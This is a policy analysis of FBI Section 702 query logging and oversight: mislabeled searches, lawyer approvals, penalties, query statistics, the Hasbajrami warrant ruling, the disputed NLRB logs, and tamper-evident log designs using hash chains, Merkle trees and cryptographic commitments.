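A search can also escape the checks even when it is logged. FBI staff must label each query by whether it uses a term that identifies a U.S. person, and the label determines which rules the software applies. Labeling a U.S. person query as a non-U.S. person query, which NSD calls an undermark, can let the search go through without a written reason or a lawyer's approval. An overmark is the opposite mistake, labeling a search for a foreigner as a U.S. person query. Overmarks distort the count of U.S. person queries and waste reviewers' time, but they don't remove anyone's protection.

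NSD found more than 60,000 mislabeled queries in 2021, many of them from large batches. Over 90 percent were undermarks, meaning that FBI staff labeled at least 54,000 searches for Americans as something else. NSD reviews only some of the FBI's queries, so the full number was probably higher. In 2022 and 2023, most of the labeling errors NSD found were overmarks, which suggests that staff had become more careful about searches for Americans.

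Undermarks are hard to find because auditors start with the searches labeled as U.S. person queries. RISAA reinforces this by requiring the Justice Department to audit every query with that label, but not every query without it. Auditors therefore find an undermark only if they also check some of the queries without the label.

The right label is not always obvious, even to a careful searcher. When FBI staff don't know whether someone is a U.S. person, they apply presumptions from the FBI's query rules. Cloud customers could be especially confusing, because surveillance law and export law classify companies differently. FISA generally treats a company incorporated in the United States as a U.S. person, while the chip export rules also consider where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Delaware company with a parent in Shanghai could therefore be a U.S. person under FISA and a Chinese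 customer under the export rules. An export analyst who thought of it as Chinese would be likely to choose the wrong label. Software could reduce these mistakes by filling in the label from the company's registration and asking the analyst to confirm it.

### Automatic searches, copies and patterns

Some searches run automatically, so there is no human searcher to record. The FBI's system had standing alerts that automatically marked items containing raw Section 702 data, and these alerts may have involved queries. One alert marked items as empty to help staff manage their work, but it sometimes marked emails that had no message but did have header information, such as an address. The FBI's deletion software could then treat a marked item as if somebody had reviewed it and keep it longer than the rules allow.

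The FBI turned this alert off in October 2024. The bureau could not tell how many items it had kept for too long, because the system did not distinguish markings made by an alert from those made by a person. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court thought the harm was probably small, since nearly empty items contain little private information. But the same gap would matter more if the automatic process handled full messages or complete customer files.

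The NSA has a system that can automatically search Section 702 data for phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers that the agency already monitors under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs much of its surveillance abroad. No one confirms that each search meets the NSA's query standard. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, so an identifier could qualify under the order but not under FISA. The government argued in December 2024 that internal policies close this gap in practice, but the court was not fully convinced and asked for more information. Even a complete log of these searches would not contain a reason for each one, so an auditor would have to examine the rule that triggered them.

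Query logs can also miss searches of copied data. FISA's definition of a query covers only unminimized data. Once an agent has reviewed a message and put it into a case file under the privacy procedures, a colleague who searches the case file is not running a Section 702 query, even if the search is for an American's name. The case system may keep its own log, but it will not necessarily require the same justification or approval.

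The hypothetical analyst creates this situation by saving a customer list to a case file. The original log shows that the list left the database but nothing after that. If the analyst had downloaded the list as a spreadsheet, later searches of it might leave no record anywhere. An agency can limit this problem by restricting downloads or by keeping copies in a system that logs searches the same way. If it allows exports, the log should at least record what the official took and where it went, so an auditor knows where to look next.

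The last gap is searches that name nobody. An export analyst might ask for every customer that rented more than a thousand advanced chips for over a month and paid in cryptocurrency. Officials trying to find hidden Chinese customers would have good reasons to run searches like this, because they don't yet know whom they are looking for. But the FBI's extra checks apply to search terms that are likely to identify a U.S. person, and this search contains no such terms. Under rules modeled on the FBI's, it would not count as a U.S. person query even if most of the customers it returned were American start-ups.

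An analyst can also search for a particular customer without entering its name. An analyst who knows roughly when a rival's company opened its account, how many chips it rents and how it pays could combine those details until only that company matches. A log that kept just the search terms would show a few dates and numbers. To detect this, an auditor would need the full set of search conditions, the number of customers who matched, and the names of those whose records the analyst opened.

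## Approval before a search and penalties after it

A query log lets auditors find an improper search after it happens. Between 2019 and 2024, the FBI also tried to prevent improper searches of Section 702 data. It changed its software, required lawyers to approve searches in advance, and penalized staff who broke the rules. Congress wrote most of these reforms into RISAA in April 2024 and added some of its own.

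RISAA also required the DOJ Office of the Inspector General to determine which reforms had helped. The inspector general could not measure any single reform's effect because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years. It relied on NSD's audits, court opinions and interviews. But several reforms targeted one kind of error, and we can check whether that error became rarer.

### Changes to the search software

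In summer 2021, on orders from the Justice Department's leadership, the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default. A search now covers the data only if the user opts in. The software can also remind users who have not opted in that their search excludes the data, in case they need it.

The inspector general found that the new default eliminated most of the improper searches that staff had run by accident. U.S. person queries also fell sharply within months. The FISC compared the three months after the change with three months earlier in 2021 and called the new default "the only apparent explanation" for the drop. That is probably a little too confident, since the FBI had also begun requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of queries in June 2021. The evidence for this reform is still better than for any of the others, and the new default works even if the user does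 not understand the rules.

Since fall 2021, staff have had to type out their reason for a search instead of choosing one from a menu. This requirement is meant to prevent a different error, which is searching without thinking about the query standard. An agent who wants to search for a chip broker in California has to write something like "the broker emailed the target on March 3 about an order." If the agent can't think of such a fact, that is a reason to stop.

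NSD later found several cases in which staff had used workarounds to read the results of a search without giving a reason. The FBI ended these workarounds in September 2023, when it began requiring staff to give a reason before searching.

The share of NSD-reviewed queries that failed the query standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to less than 1 percent in the year after RISAA. NSD and the inspector general both think that typed reasons contributed to the decline. But the opt-in default, batch approvals and new training began around the same time, so the figures are better evidence for the reforms as a group than for typed reasons alone.

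The FBI requires written reasons only for U.S. person queries, but since June 2023 one mid-sized field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search. Its lawyers told the inspector general that they could manage the work, and its agents liked the "top cover" of a record made at the time of the search. Other witnesses worried about the burden on staff who run dozens or hundreds of searches. Another advantage of the office's rule is that it still applies when someone mislabels a search for an American.

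### Approval by lawyers

In June 2021 the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more queries, and in September 2023 it extended the rule to all batches. A second person now reviews the decision to run a batch before any mistake in it is repeated across many queries.

Staff ran 153 approved batches in the nine months from March 2022, but only two in the nine months from September 2023 and 27 in the following year. NSD had traced tens of thousands of improper queries to batches run from 2019 to 2021. Since the rule began to cover all batches, NSD has found only two queries in them that failed the query standard. NSD checks every batch, so sampling does not affect this result. However, the result does not show how well lawyers would cope if staff again ran hundreds of batches a year.

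RISAA extended prior approval to every U.S. person query on April 20, 2024, and the FBI put the rule into effect the same day. The statute allows either a supervisor or a lawyer to approve a query, but the FBI has so far allowed only lawyers to do so, usually the chief lawyer of the searcher's own field office. An approval lasts for up to 180 days.

Some staff wanted experienced supervisors to be able to approve routine queries, to relieve the lawyers in busy offices. Dan Bongino, who became the FBI's Deputy Director in March 2025, decided against this for the time being. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General advised the FBI to study the risks before allowing it, and to start with a pilot program. This caution seems sensible, since a supervisor who wants results from an investigation has more reason than a lawyer to approve a poorly justified search.

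Approval does little good if the lawyers giving it misread the query standard, as the FBI did in the years of the worst violations. In November 2021, the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) worked with the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on detailed guidance with examples of proper and improper queries. In 2022, the FBI required everyone with access to Section 702 data to take an interactive course, and the government rewrote the FBI's query rules to spell out the standard. The inspector general could not isolate the effect of the training, but approval probably works better now that the lawyers and NSD apply the same standard.

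Lawyers had already approved most of the U.S. person queries that have failed the standard since RISAA, but the searcher then mistyped the term or left out an approved limit. A lawyer's approval cannot prevent errors made later in a separate system, though software could by copying the approved terms and limits straight into the search.

RISAA's emergency exception lets staff run a U.S. person query without approval if they reasonably believe it could help prevent death or serious injury. They still have to write down their reasons, and in the year after RISAA, NSD found three emergency queries with inadequate written reasons. There were only three emergency batches between March 2022 and May 2025. Writing down the reason takes the agent perhaps a minute, and without it an auditor could not tell a real threat from an excuse.

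### Searches for politicians and journalists

Since March 2022, searches for some people have needed approval from the FBI's second-highest official. The Justice Department's leadership ordered this after NSD found improper queries about a member of Congress and several government employees. Under RISAA's version, the Deputy Director must approve any query that uses a term identifying:

- a U.S. elected official, or an appointee of the president or a governor
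- a U.S. political candidate
- a U.S. political organization or someone prominent in one
- a U.S. news organization or one of its members

FBI policy also requires a senior national security lawyer to agree. For religious organizations and their prominent members, an FBI lawyer's approval is enough. The FBI used to require a lawyer's approval for searches connected with universities too, but dropped that requirement after Congress left universities off RISAA's list.

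Paul Abbate, the Deputy Director until January 2025, told the inspector general that he considered whether each search was necessary as well as legal. He refused several, either because of "optics" or because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. Some requests went unanswered for weeks or months. In the year after RISAA, NSD found no search in these categories that failed the query standard, although staff ran a few without the right approval. In one case, an employee correctly wrote on the approval form that seven searches about the media needed the Deputy Director's approval. A lawyer approved the form without mentioning this requirement, and the employee ran the searches without marking them as sensitive. The software did not stop the searches because it relies on the user to mark them.

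The FBI records the requests that the Deputy Director approves, but not the ones the Deputy Director refuses. The inspector general recommended recording both. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy, since a refused request never leads to a search. The inspector general answered that a spreadsheet would be enough to keep the record.

The inspector general has the better argument. Suppose a Deputy Director approved most requests to search for one party's politicians and refused most requests to search for the other's. Each approved request might look reasonable on its own, so an auditor would need to see the refusals to notice the bias.

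RISAA also bars political appointees from helping to approve sensitive or batch queries. The inspector general found no violations, but the ban depends on how the government classifies a job. The FBI says its only political appointee is the Director. Bongino was not a career FBI employee before becoming Deputy Director, but the FBI appointed him through its process for career executives, so the ban does not apply to him. An administration can therefore bring in an outsider to decide on searches about politicians and journalists without breaking the rule. This does not mean that Bongino decided them improperly, and one FBI witness said his approach at first resembled Abbate's. Bongino declined to be interviewed, and the inspector general did not try to compel testimony because Bongino had held the job for only about a month of the period under review.

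If the FBI searches for a member of Congress by name or other identifying information, the Director must promptly tell that member and the congressional leadership. The Director, who is the FBI's only acknowledged political appointee, can withhold the notice if it would impede an investigation. The FBI told the inspector general that it gave no such notices in the year after RISAA. That could mean that nobody ran such a search or that the Director withheld the notice.

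### Penalties and warnings

The FBI introduced formal penalties for improper queries in June 2023, after members of Congress asked what had happened to the employees responsible for earlier violations. FBI lawyers investigate each case and hear the employee's explanation, and an assistant director decides whether the employee was negligent. The penalties increase with each finding of negligence within 24 months:

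1. The employee loses access to FISA data until they have retaken the training and had individual counseling from a lawyer.
2. The employee must also watch an NSD audit, and a lawyer must approve all their queries for between two weeks and a year.
3. The employee loses access while an assistant director reviews their whole record and decides whether they should get it back.

Suspected reckless or deliberate violations go straight to the FBI's Inspection Division, which handles misconduct. Since July 2024, staff who approve improper queries can also face penalties. Since October 2023, the heads of field offices have had to hold meetings about FISA compliance at least twice a year, as part of an assessment that can affect their bonuses and promotions. The inspector general could not tell whether these meetings reduced violations.

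By November 18, 2024, the FBI had decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. It had found no employee negligent more than once. It had referred one employee to the Inspection Division for possibly deliberately skipping approval before searching for members of the media.

Penalties were few partly because many of the cases involved typing errors. But the FBI also excused some searches that failed the query standard because the employee had too little evidence of a link to a foreign power. One of the six negligence cases looks more serious than negligence. The employee labeled a search for an American as a search for a foreigner to see the results without typing a reason. The search itself met the query standard, but the mislabeling bypassed a safeguard. RISAA's call for zero tolerance of willful misconduct will have little effect if the FBI classifies this kind of behavior as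 negligence.

Official accounts differ on whether employees involved in an improper query automatically lose access. According to the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, the FBI immediately suspends their access until it has reviewed the case. The inspector general found that suspension is not automatic, and that officials sometimes waive it when they expect to find no negligence, as with a typing error. The inspector general's account is more detailed and draws on interviews with people who run the process.

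The inspector general concluded that the penalties had probably improved compliance, but could not say by how much. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information*, published in JAMA Network Open in 2022, describes an experiment with a milder response at a large academic medical center, where monitoring software had detected 444 employees opening patients' records without authorization. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them but not to the other 225. Four of the warned employees (2 percent) opened records without authorization again, compared with 90 of the others (40 percent).

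The difference is very large, but it comes from one hospital, and the journal classifies the trial as nonrandomized. Hospital staff who look up a neighbor's records usually know that they shouldn't, so a message showing that someone has noticed may be enough to stop them. Many of the FBI's violations came from people who thought they were following the rules, so a warning would have to explain the mistake.

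The trial suggests that a quick response matters, and the FBI's penalties have been slow. Some employees waited several months for a decision, partly because the FBI started with a backlog of older cases. It now has a faster process for employees with three or fewer typing errors. The FBI's internal auditors try to review each week's U.S. person queries within about a week, and they email the searcher if something looks wrong. That is closer to what the hospital did, but nobody has tested its effect at the FBI.

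### What the falling number of searches shows

The government publishes a yearly estimate of the FBI's U.S. person queries.

| Year ending in November | U.S. person queries | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Searches included Section 702 data by default |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Very large batches early in the year; opt-in default and batch approval from summer |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year of the opt-in default; Deputy Director approval from March |
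| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties from June; approval for all batches from September |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyer approval for every U.S. person query from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full reporting year under RISAA |

These figures count a phone number once even if three agents search for it. The government used to count every search. By that method it reported up to 3.4 million queries for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022, according to Just Security. Comparing the 3.4 million with a later figure from the table therefore exaggerates the fall. The inspector general's total of about 9,089 queries for the year after RISAA may include repeats and covers different months, so it does not contradict the 5,518.

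The 2021 figure is also a poor starting point because the FBI ran many large batches in the first half of that year for a single investigation into foreign hackers trying to break into US infrastructure. These batches account for most of the increase over 2020. Comparing 2020 with 2025 avoids this problem and still shows a fall of 99 percent.

The increase in 2025 is harder to interpret. An FBI letter to Congress reported the new total without explaining the rise, according to The Record. The letter also gave the share of queries that returned any Section 702 data, even if only details such as email addresses and times. This share fell from 38 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*. Multiplying these shares by the totals gives about 2,100 queries that returned data in each year, so the number hardly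 changed even though the FBI searched for more Americans in 2025.

The totals for 2024 and 2025 also omit searches made with the FBI's unlogged participants filter. The downward trend could still be roughly right if staff had used the filter at a steady rate for years. But from April 2024, a normal search for an American required a form and a lawyer's approval, while the filter required neither, so some staff may have used the filter more, even without meaning to avoid the rules. There is no evidence that they did, but nobody can check, so part of the 2024 fall could come from staff using the filter in place of normal searches.

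Even with this gap, the decline is good evidence that the FBI now searches for far fewer Americans than it did in 2020 or 2021. The FISC wrote in April 2024 that the decline "alone" showed the FBI's searches had become less intrusive overall. Audits provide the evidence on whether the remaining searches are proper, which the decline does not show.

The fall also gives little indication of how many improper searches the reforms prevented. In 2021, more than 90 percent of the queries that NSD reviewed met the query standard. If those were at all typical, most of the searches that have disappeared since then would have passed an audit. Some were probably pointless, because the software had included Section 702 data whether or not the user wanted it, but others may have been useful.

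### Whether staff now search too little

Several FBI and NSD officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they were very concerned about the decline. They feared that staff were not running searches they should, and that the FBI could miss signs of an attack.

They suggested three causes. One is the paperwork, since staff must fill in a long form and write a justification for each U.S. person query. Another is "audit fatigue." NSD and the FBI's own auditors both review every U.S. person query, and an agent may have to answer questions about a search weeks or months later. The third is fear of discipline, and several witnesses had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail." Since most searches find nothing, an agent may decide, as witnesses described, that a search is not worth the effort.

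The evidence that agents are reluctant to run searches is weak. None of the interviewees who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, although some had heard that colleagues were. The FBI, NSD and the inspector general have not analyzed the causes of the decline in searches. The inspector general's public report describes no threat that the FBI missed because someone decided not to search. But agents may not want to admit to an inspector general that they avoid part of their job, and the log does not record searches that they chose not to run.

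Different causes seem to have mattered at different times. The steepest fall, from 2021 to 2022, followed the opt-in default and batch approval but came before the penalties existed, so fear of discipline cannot explain it. That fear could explain part of the fall of about 90 percent from 2023 to 2024, when the penalties were new and RISAA had just added the approval form. Researchers could test whether it did by asking agents to review a sample of closed investigations and mark where a proper search might have helped but nobody ran one.

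Some remedies would not weaken the safeguards. The inspector general recommended that the FBI's auditors stop duplicating NSD's work, which would mean fewer questions for agents. Almost every witness wanted a practice system where new staff could learn to write queries without risking a violation, but the FBI's main search system is too old to include one. The FBI has also developed a "Query Assistant," which rates a proposed query as low, medium or high risk and explains why. Some witnesses worried that it would deter more legitimate searches, because an agent might respond to a high-risk rating by dropping the search instead of fixing its wording or asking a lawyer.

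### The case for a warrant

All of these approvals come from inside the FBI, but many privacy advocates want a judge to decide instead. In most versions of the proposal, the FBI would need either a criminal warrant or an individual FISA order before reading an American's messages in Section 702 data, with exceptions for emergencies and other security needs. Either would require probable cause, a much higher standard than a reasonable likelihood of finding foreign intelligence. The House rejected a warrant amendment in 2024 in a 212–212 tie.

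The main court case is United States v. Hasbajrami. In September 2011 the FBI arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a U.S. permanent resident, at a New York airport on the way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only later that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. He withdrew the plea and asked the court to exclude that evidence, but the judge refused. Hasbajrami then pleaded guilty again and appealed.

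In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, ruled that the government had not needed a warrant to collect Hasbajrami's emails with foreign targets. But it held that searching the stored emails for information about an American is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and must itself be reasonable. The court compared the stored emails to a phone that police take during an arrest. Police may keep the phone, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that they generally need a warrant to search it. The judges were also concerned that the government could amass a huge store of messages and search it for any American without a reason to suspect that person. They did not have enough information about the searches to rule on them, so they sent the case back to the trial court.

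The trial judge, LaShann DeArcy Hall, ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant. According to Common Dreams, the decision dates from December and became public later. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains that it is the first by any federal court to require a warrant for a Section 702 query. The government had argued that an exception for foreign intelligence applied. That exception requires that the search have a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and that getting a warrant be likely to hinder the search. The judge accepted that the first condition was met. But the FBI had run its searches over many months, with no fast-moving threat, and the government could not explain how a warrant would have hindered them.

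The ruling did not help Hasbajrami much. The judge let the evidence stand, finding that the agents had acted in good faith because they had followed rules that a court had approved. The Second Circuit heard a second appeal on April 28, 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that supports the warrant ruling.

Unlike the trial judge, the FISC held in 2024 that the FBI can search for Americans in Section 702 data without a warrant, because the rules for collecting, handling and searching the data together satisfy the Fourth Amendment. If the Second Circuit upholds the warrant ruling, the FISC could keep approving searches without warrants, while trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont could exclude the resulting evidence. Excluding evidence would affect prosecutions, but most intelligence searches never lead to one. Critics point out that the government could often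 avoid the ruling by claiming that a search was urgent.

The government's main reply is that it often searches for information about an American at the start of an inquiry, when it doesn't yet have probable cause. Suppose the FBI learns that foreign hackers are targeting US chip designers and wants to know whether the hackers have mentioned a particular company in Oregon. The company has done nothing wrong, so a judge would have no grounds for treating it as a foreign agent, and the search might help protect it. An exception for consent could cover this case, but only if the FBI can contact the company without revealing the investigation.

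FBI Director Kash Patel and others also argue that getting a warrant takes too long when agents need information in real time. An emergency exception would deal with the most urgent cases, but not with useful searches that aren't urgent. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* quotes NPR as reporting that, according to the government, more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief relies on Section 702 information. That figure supports collecting the data, but it doesn't show how much of the value comes from searching it for Americans.

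Another objection is that requiring warrants would overwhelm the courts. Brennan Center writers reply in Just Security that this objection was more plausible when the FBI reported 200,000 queries a year. Most proposals would also let the FBI check without a warrant whether an American had been in contact with a target, so it would need a warrant only if there were communications to read.

On the 2025 figures, that would mean at most about 2,100 applications, and probably fewer, because some of those searches returned no message content. That would still be a lot of work for the FISC, which issued 278 orders in 2025 under the parts of FISA that require probable cause, according to ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Ordinary federal judges could take the criminal cases, but the FISC would probably need more judges or staff. Adding them is manageable, and this objection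 is much weaker than the one about probable cause.

The Just Security article also argues that a warrant rule would end audit fatigue. A judge would refuse an agent's weak application, so the agent would not have to fear discipline later. This argument is only partly convincing. Applying to a judge is likely to take longer than filling in a form for the office lawyer, so the paperwork could discourage even more searches. A warrant rule also would not prevent accidental searches, so the FBI would still need logs and audits.

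The strongest argument for requiring a warrant is that judges are independent of the FBI. Internal approval appears from the logged searches to have worked well since 2021, but the FBI's leaders choose the approvers and could replace them. A judge would be much harder to pressure into approving a search for a political opponent. However, the proposed rule would protect only U.S. persons, so the FBI would still not need a judge's approval to search for a foreign company that rents computing from an American cloud provider.

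## Logs that the searching agency cannot quietly alter

Most query logs are stored on the searching agency's own computers, where an administrator may be able to edit an entry, delete it or turn off logging. A tamper-evident log lets someone outside the agency detect a change to any past entry.

### The disputed logs at the labor board

In April 2025 a whistleblower alleged this kind of interference at the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles complaints about unfair labor practices. Daniel Berulis, who worked on the board's cloud systems, made the allegation in a sworn declaration attached to Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). He says that in early March 2025 a manager passed on instructions to create the most powerful type of account for staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE),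 the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, and to keep no records of creating the accounts.

According to Berulis, someone with such an account can hide logs from other administrators, send them elsewhere or, in some applications, delete them. Around March 5, he found a monitoring tool switched off and a large block of records missing. He also saw a spike in data leaving the network and estimates that about 10 gigabytes left in all. He writes that he cannot prove what the data was without the logs.

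The board's spokesman denied the allegation, saying that the board had not given DOGE access, that DOGE had not asked for any, and that an internal investigation had found no breach, according to NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025). Board officials later told Congress's audit office, GAO, that DOGE first contacted them on April 15, the day after Berulis made his disclosure. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) reports that auditors found no sign that DOGE staff signed in between April 16 and July 25. But the auditors did not examine March, because the board's inspector general was already investigating that period. That investigation was still open in July 2026, according to Wired's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026).

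According to a footnote in the audit, the board deleted the DOGE team's accounts on particular systems, so the auditors could not verify how much access those accounts had given. The board kept the team's main network accounts, and the auditors reviewed the sign-in logs for those. Wired also took the footnote to mean that the board had deleted the records of what DOGE staff accessed, which is more than the footnote supports.

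Better logs would have helped whichever side is right, because the board has no easy way to prove that nobody deleted records in March, and if someone did, the best evidence was lost with them. The gaps could also have an innocent cause, since Berulis himself describes the board's tools for monitoring insiders as immature, and the board's network team reported that some tools were missing or misconfigured.

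### Hash chains

Tamper-evident logs rely on cryptographic hash functions, which turn any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits whether the input is one log entry or a whole log. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who keeps the hash of a file can later check whether the file has changed.

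A log could store a separate hash for each entry, but an administrator who edited an entry could simply replace its hash too. A hash chain makes this harder by linking the entries:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash stored with the i-th entry. The software calculates h(i) from that entry and the previous hash, so it depends on every entry up to that point.

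Suppose the export-control analyst who searched for Larkfield Trading, the invented cloud customer, persuades an administrator to change the staff number in the log from 4471 to 4417. The search is the second of four log entries. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 (Larkfield search) | a904 | 3fd2 |
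| 3 | 58bb | e610 |
| 4 | d127 | 0a9c |

Entries 3 and 4 have not changed, but their hashes have, because each calculation includes the hash before it. If the administrator edits entry 2 and leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. But the administrator can remove the mismatch by replacing every hash from entry 2 onward, which an ordinary computer can do for a million entries in seconds.

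The chain therefore protects the log only if someone else has kept one of the original hashes. An inspector general who wrote down "d127" on the day of the search can recalculate the chain months later, get "0a9c", and know that somebody changed one of the first four entries. To find out which one, the inspector general would need more of the original hashes or a backup copy of the log.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

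A simple chain makes it inconvenient to check one entry in a large log. If an auditor holds only the latest hash and wants to check entry 400,000 of a million, the agency has to supply the 600,000 later entries so the auditor can recalculate the chain to the end. Many of those entries would describe secret investigations that the auditor has no reason to see.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of all the entries in a log into a single hash, called the root, which changes if any entry changes. In a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating the pairing leaves two hashes, and then the root.

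To show that entry 3 is in the log, the agency gives the auditor the entry and an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of the three hashes in that order. If the final hash equals the root that the auditor already holds, entry 3 was in the log when the agency calculated the root.

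Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor never sees the other entries.

The auditor also needs a consistency proof, which shows that the agency has only added to the log since the last check. Suppose the auditor holds the root from when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The old root is the combined hash of entries 1 to 4, so it should be the hash at the top of the new tree's left half. The agency supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8, and the auditor hashes the old root together with it. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed. Other log sizes can require more hashes, but only about 20 for a million entries.

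Neither proof can show that a search is absent from the log. If Larkfield's lawyers asked whether anyone had searched for the company, the agency could use these proofs to show that a particular search was in the log, but not that there were no others. To establish that, an auditor would have to read the whole log, or the agency would need a different kind of tree, sorted by search term.

### Why an outsider must hold the root

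An administrator who controls the whole system can rebuild a Merkle tree as easily as a hash chain. The agency therefore has to promptly send each new root to a party the administrator cannot pressure or impersonate, such as a court, an inspector general or the public.

The agency could still keep two versions of the log and send one root to the court and another to the inspector general, with valid proofs for each version. The two recipients could catch this by comparing their roots, which are only 32 bytes long. Publishing each root makes the comparison easier. The root reveals nothing useful about the searches as long as the software adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Without that number, someone who received the hash of a neighboring entry in a proof could guess likely entries, hash the guesses and look for a match.

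If the agency publishes a root every hour, an administrator has up to an hour to change a new entry without leaving evidence. An administrator could also switch the log off, which is hard to distinguish from a period without searches unless the software writes a routine entry every minute so that a gap stands out. Even with these entries, an administrator could exclude one account from logging and leave everything else running.

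A published root also can't restore a deleted entry. If the labor board had been sending hourly roots to its inspector general in March 2025, a deletion would have left it unable to produce a log that matched the earlier roots. Checking the log against those roots would have either strengthened or weakened Berulis's allegation. Recovering any deleted entries would have required a second copy of the log on a machine that the administrator could not access.

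### Public evidence about sealed orders

When an agency seeks customer data from a company, the judge commonly seals the court order, keeping it from the public for a time, and often bans the company from telling the customer. Some judges then forget to unseal the orders. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a public ledger that would contain evidence about each order without revealing whom it concerned.

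The design uses commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: someone publishes it now, nobody else can read the contents, and the person who made it cannot change the contents before opening it. In the prototype, the software adds a random 256-bit string to a document and publishes the SHA-256 hash of the two together. To open the commitment, its creator reveals the document and the random string, and anyone can check the hash. A request would go through these steps:

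1. The judge signs an order and posts a commitment to it, with the date when the seal expires.
2. The agency sends its request to the company. It also posts a commitment to the request and a mathematical argument that the request agrees with the order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment before it hands over the data. It then posts a commitment to what it released and an argument that the order covered all of it.
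4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment and show the original order.

The arguments in steps 2 and 3 are called zero-knowledge arguments because they reveal nothing beyond the fact they establish. For example, an agency can show that the email address in its request matches the one in the order without revealing the address. In 2016, authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this system, a forger could not have produced a valid argument, because no judge would have committed to a matching order.

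Linking a request to a particular order might reveal too much, for instance in a district where one judge handles few cases. An agency can instead give a cryptographic argument that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders, without revealing which. Frankle and colleagues measured the size and speed of such arguments on a computer with 16 processor cores. Each argument took up 287 bytes, plus the commitments it referred to. Creating one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. Checking the simplest ones took a few milliseconds, and checking a match against 1,000 orders took about a third of a second. The agency and company would each need to store files of up to about a gigabyte to create the arguments, but someone checking them would need far less storage.

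This overhead is small for a process that often takes hours or days. But the prototype can show only that someone knows the contents of a commitment, or that the contents of two commitments match. Showing that a company released only the records covered by an order would take more complicated arguments, which the prototype does not include. The system also cannot show that the order was justified, because every later step can still pass verification if a judge approves a weak application.

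The same design lets courts publish totals, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times, without any judge revealing their own figure. Each judge's software splits the figure into twelve pieces that are meaningless separately and sends one to each of the twelve regional federal appeals courts. The appeals courts' computers jointly calculate the total without reassembling any judge's figure in a readable form. In tests, simple totals for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds, but counting how many judges exceeded a threshold took tens of minutes. The tests simulated the courts as separate processes on one machine, so the calculations would take longer over a real network. That is still fast enough for figures that courts publish once or twice a year.

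All the zero-knowledge arguments depend on a set-up step that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could later create valid-looking arguments for false claims. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, do the set-up together. The set-up is then safe if at least one of them follows the procedure and destroys its part of the secret.

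An earlier proposal, Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017), would let the public check that officials' recorded actions comply with a secret rule. It would also stop officials from back-dating a rule to fit what they had already done. This could be useful for the FISC, whose March 2026 ruling on search filters is still unpublished. The public still could not judge whether the secret rule was a good one.

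Section 702 queries lack the company that checks requests in Frankle's design, because the FBI searches data it already holds, but part of the design could still help. The lawyer who approves a search could commit to the approved terms and limits, and the FBI's search software could commit to what the agent typed, with an argument that the two match. The court could then immediately see a mistyped name or a missing date limit, the errors that caused most of the recent violations of the query standard. Copying the approved terms into the search software automatically would be easier, but it would not give the court its own evidence.

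### Designs that block access until a record exists

A ledger can show that something is wrong with a request, but a careless or dishonest company could still hand over the data. In 2014 Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh proposed a system that would prevent the investigator from reading a record until the court had published a sealed version of the order for it. According to *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, a summary from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, only the court and the investigator can tell which record the order covers until the court unseals it. If someone later challenges the order, the court can unseal it for everyone to see.

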